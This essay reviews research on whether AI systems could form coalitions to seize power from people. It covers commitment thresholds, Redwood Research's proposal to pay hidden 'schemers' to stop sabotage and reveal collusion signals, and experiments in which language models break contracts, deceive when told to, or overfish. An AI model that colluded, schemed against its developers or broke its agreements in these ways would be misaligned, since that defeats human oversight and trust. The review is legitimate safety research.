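The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and to vary between systems. He thinks it will be only modestly above the human level when people hand control of the world to AI systems. Until then, people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond. Many systems could still end up acting as one, but on Barnett's view that would happen only after the handover.

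Coalitions could form suddenly even if the ability to make credible commitments improves gradually. In one version of the earlier example, commitment problems accounted for 50 of the 60 percentage points of risk in each shaky partnership. Suppose a technology removes a steadily growing share of those 50 points. Partners who would lose three times as much from a betrayal as they would gain from a kept promise accept any risk below 25 percent. None of them will join until the technology has removed more than 70 percent of the commitment risk, at which point they all will.

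But the stakes vary between coalitions. Partners who would lose as much as they stand to gain would join once the technology had removed 20 percent of the temptation to betray. Those who would lose nine times as much would not join even if it removed all of the temptation, because the remaining 10 percent risk is at their limit. Members of a plot to seize power from people are probably in the second group, since a member whose partners betrayed it could lose everything. People would then see low-stakes AI coalitions first, which supports Barnett. They would get less warning if many systems faced the same stakes and judged them the same way, as copies of one model might.

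### Promises between lawbreakers

A second reply comes from an online discussion of how Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might lead to a takeover. One participant argued that people can make credible offers through legal institutions they are committed to upholding, but AI systems plotting a takeover could not use those institutions. Because the AI systems would also be breaking the law and lying to people, their promises to one another would be less credible, much as revolutionary factions often turn on each other after undermining the rule of law. A single faction could also ruin the plot by reporting the others to people for a reward.

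Another participant answered that the plotters would not rely on promises but would try to ensure that each of them kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Such self-enforcing terms would restrict the coalition as they restrict alliances, because each member would have to be able to defend its own share. The first participant accepted this but noted that people could use the same method and have the law as well. This reply is weaker if AI systems can bind one another through code, which needs no court. The first participant conceded that a superintelligent AI might use commitment technology that people did not know about or would refuse to use.

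People could also use better commitment technology to make deals with AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. The developer would offer such a system payment for admitting its aims, ending its sabotage and revealing any signals it uses to collude with other systems. Because an AI system cannot enforce a contract in court, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of it would probably stay in escrow until people had better tools to judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

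Redwood Research borrows Fearon's 1995 list of reasons why rational actors end up in costly conflicts: private information, issues the parties cannot divide, and commitment problems. It identifies the credibility of human promises as the main bottleneck. A developer can compensate for doubt with a larger offer. If an AI system values its best alternative at 1 and sees a 50 percent chance of payment, the developer's offer must be worth more than 2, and at 10 percent it must be worth more than 10. But an implausibly large offer may seem less credible.

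A weak system could help a stronger successor take over and hope for a reward, but the successor does not exist yet and cannot agree to anything. People can negotiate now, which gives them an advantage unless the weak system can expect its successor to share its goals. Developers might also have to reward cooperation that a well-designed system would have given without a reward.

### Experiments with contracts

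Researchers have recently begun to test what language models do when they can sign contracts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times. In some games the players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. Each model proposed a contract, the models voted, and the software enforced the winning contract if the players accepted it.

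In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several other arrangements. In the table, 0 percent is the result if everybody defects and 100 percent is the result if everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points become more common.

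| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts | 80% | nearly 100% |

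The rise from 7 to 80 percent matches the prediction in step 4. But the experiment assumed both conditions that the selection argument leaves open, because the researchers supplied perfect enforcement and chose games in which a deal could benefit everyone. In theory, all of the arrangements can sustain full cooperation between rational players, but the models cooperated much more under some than others. A commitment technology may therefore produce fewer coalitions in practice than the theory allows.

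*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises that take time to fulfil. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player had almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. On average across six models, players broke 32 percent of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

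The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the share of games in which both finished rose from 61 to 79 percent. Where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68 percent, while the stronger player did not gain significantly.

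A different kind of contract, which another model interpreted from the text of the players' conversation, made outcomes worse. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in only 46 percent of games with these contracts. Players proposed fewer additional trades and often cited the contract as the reason, although on average it did not cover all the squares they needed. Enforcement seems to have replaced some informal cooperation, which critics of coercive sanctions fear could also happen between states.

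Haiku 4.5 kept its informal promises more reliably than any other model and accepted the fewest contracts, 67 percent against an average of 86 percent. It may have accepted fewer because it would have cooperated without them, as some states would help each other without a treaty, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

### Do language models screen their agreements?

The argument's first two steps concern how actors behave when nobody enforces their promises. Sajja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* with three recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models negotiated catering contracts as customer or supplier, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. However, the models accepted deals that left them worse off about 15 percent of the time, and unless prompted they left out clauses for events such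 as spoiled ingredients.

To test whether the models would keep a contract, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and paired each model with a program that complied until the model broke the terms. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90 percent as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods. Among suppliers, the rate was 16 percent for Gemini, 29 percent for GPT and 42 percent for Claude.

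Breaches were just as common when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty was not the main cause. The breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent when the prompt forbade breaking a contract first or described incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. The models usually earned less as a result.

Unlike careful governments, these models signed almost everything and wrote few protective clauses. They also often broke contracts that they had not negotiated. If AI systems behave like this outside the laboratory, their violation rate would be a better guide to their commitment problems than the alliance violation rate is to those of governments, because fewer doubtful agreements would be missing from the record. However, the experiment does not show whether the models would have refused the contracts they broke, and models that suffered from bad agreements over many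 rounds might learn to screen them out.

### Experiments with readable programs

AI systems can trust one another's code only if they can predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

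Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose one in eight of the programs that a model judged cooperative would defect. A player could accept that risk if betrayal would lose it three times as much as cooperation would gain it, but not if betrayal would lose it nine times as much. The test was also easier than most real cases, because the programs were complete and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

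Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a single model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. They told some versions of the model to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where this helped. Each version could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's current code while they played. The deceptive version did not substantially outscore its opponents. In simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where successful versions spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive version could take over, depending on the starting mix. In similar simulations of a more complicated game about collecting coins, the version told only to maximise its score always took over.

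Being able to read an opponent's code is useful as a commitment device only if the players use it, and the programs made much less use of their opponents' code after the first round. The model mostly adapted to what had happened in earlier rounds, so repeated play may have accounted for much of the cooperation.

AI systems will probably know less about each other than these programs did. Duclaux and colleagues studied simple programs that received only partial information about their opponents, and found that the more the programs knew, the more cooperation they could sustain. With no information, the programs play the ordinary game, in which both defect. This result fits Barnett's expectation of gradual growth, but the programs were not language models, and the researchers specified what each could learn.

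### Copies and strangers

Two AI systems that share a goal may cooperate without any way to make binding commitments. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described many agents acting together toward a shared goal during a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents in such reports ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for self-interested players. It is less puzzling if the agents shared a goal, as copies of one model with the same task probably would. An agent whose only goal is the group's result loses nothing by ending its run, so it needs no promise from the others.

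However, sharing a model does not ensure that agents keep their promises to each other. Wyse and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself, but told each copy to maximise its own score, and the copies still broke about a third of their informal promises. We can therefore learn little from agents that share a goal about partners with different goals, even if those partners are built in the same way. The mixed groups in Tewolde and colleagues' study are a closer test of such partners, although every player wanted the same kind of points and could use them to compensate the others. Real AI systems with different aims may have nothing they all value and can exchange.

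*Social Priors* (2026) tested groups of five agents sharing a fishery that would collapse if they caught too much. Four of the agents could sustain it among themselves, but researchers had trained the fifth to behave antisocially, and no group with such a member kept the fishery going for twelve months. In one run, the antisocial agent, Luke, caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. When they objected, he agreed to take 10 the next time but kept planning excuses for later catches. A binding limit would have held Luke to his word, but he would have had to accept it first, and without it he could catch three times as much as anyone else.
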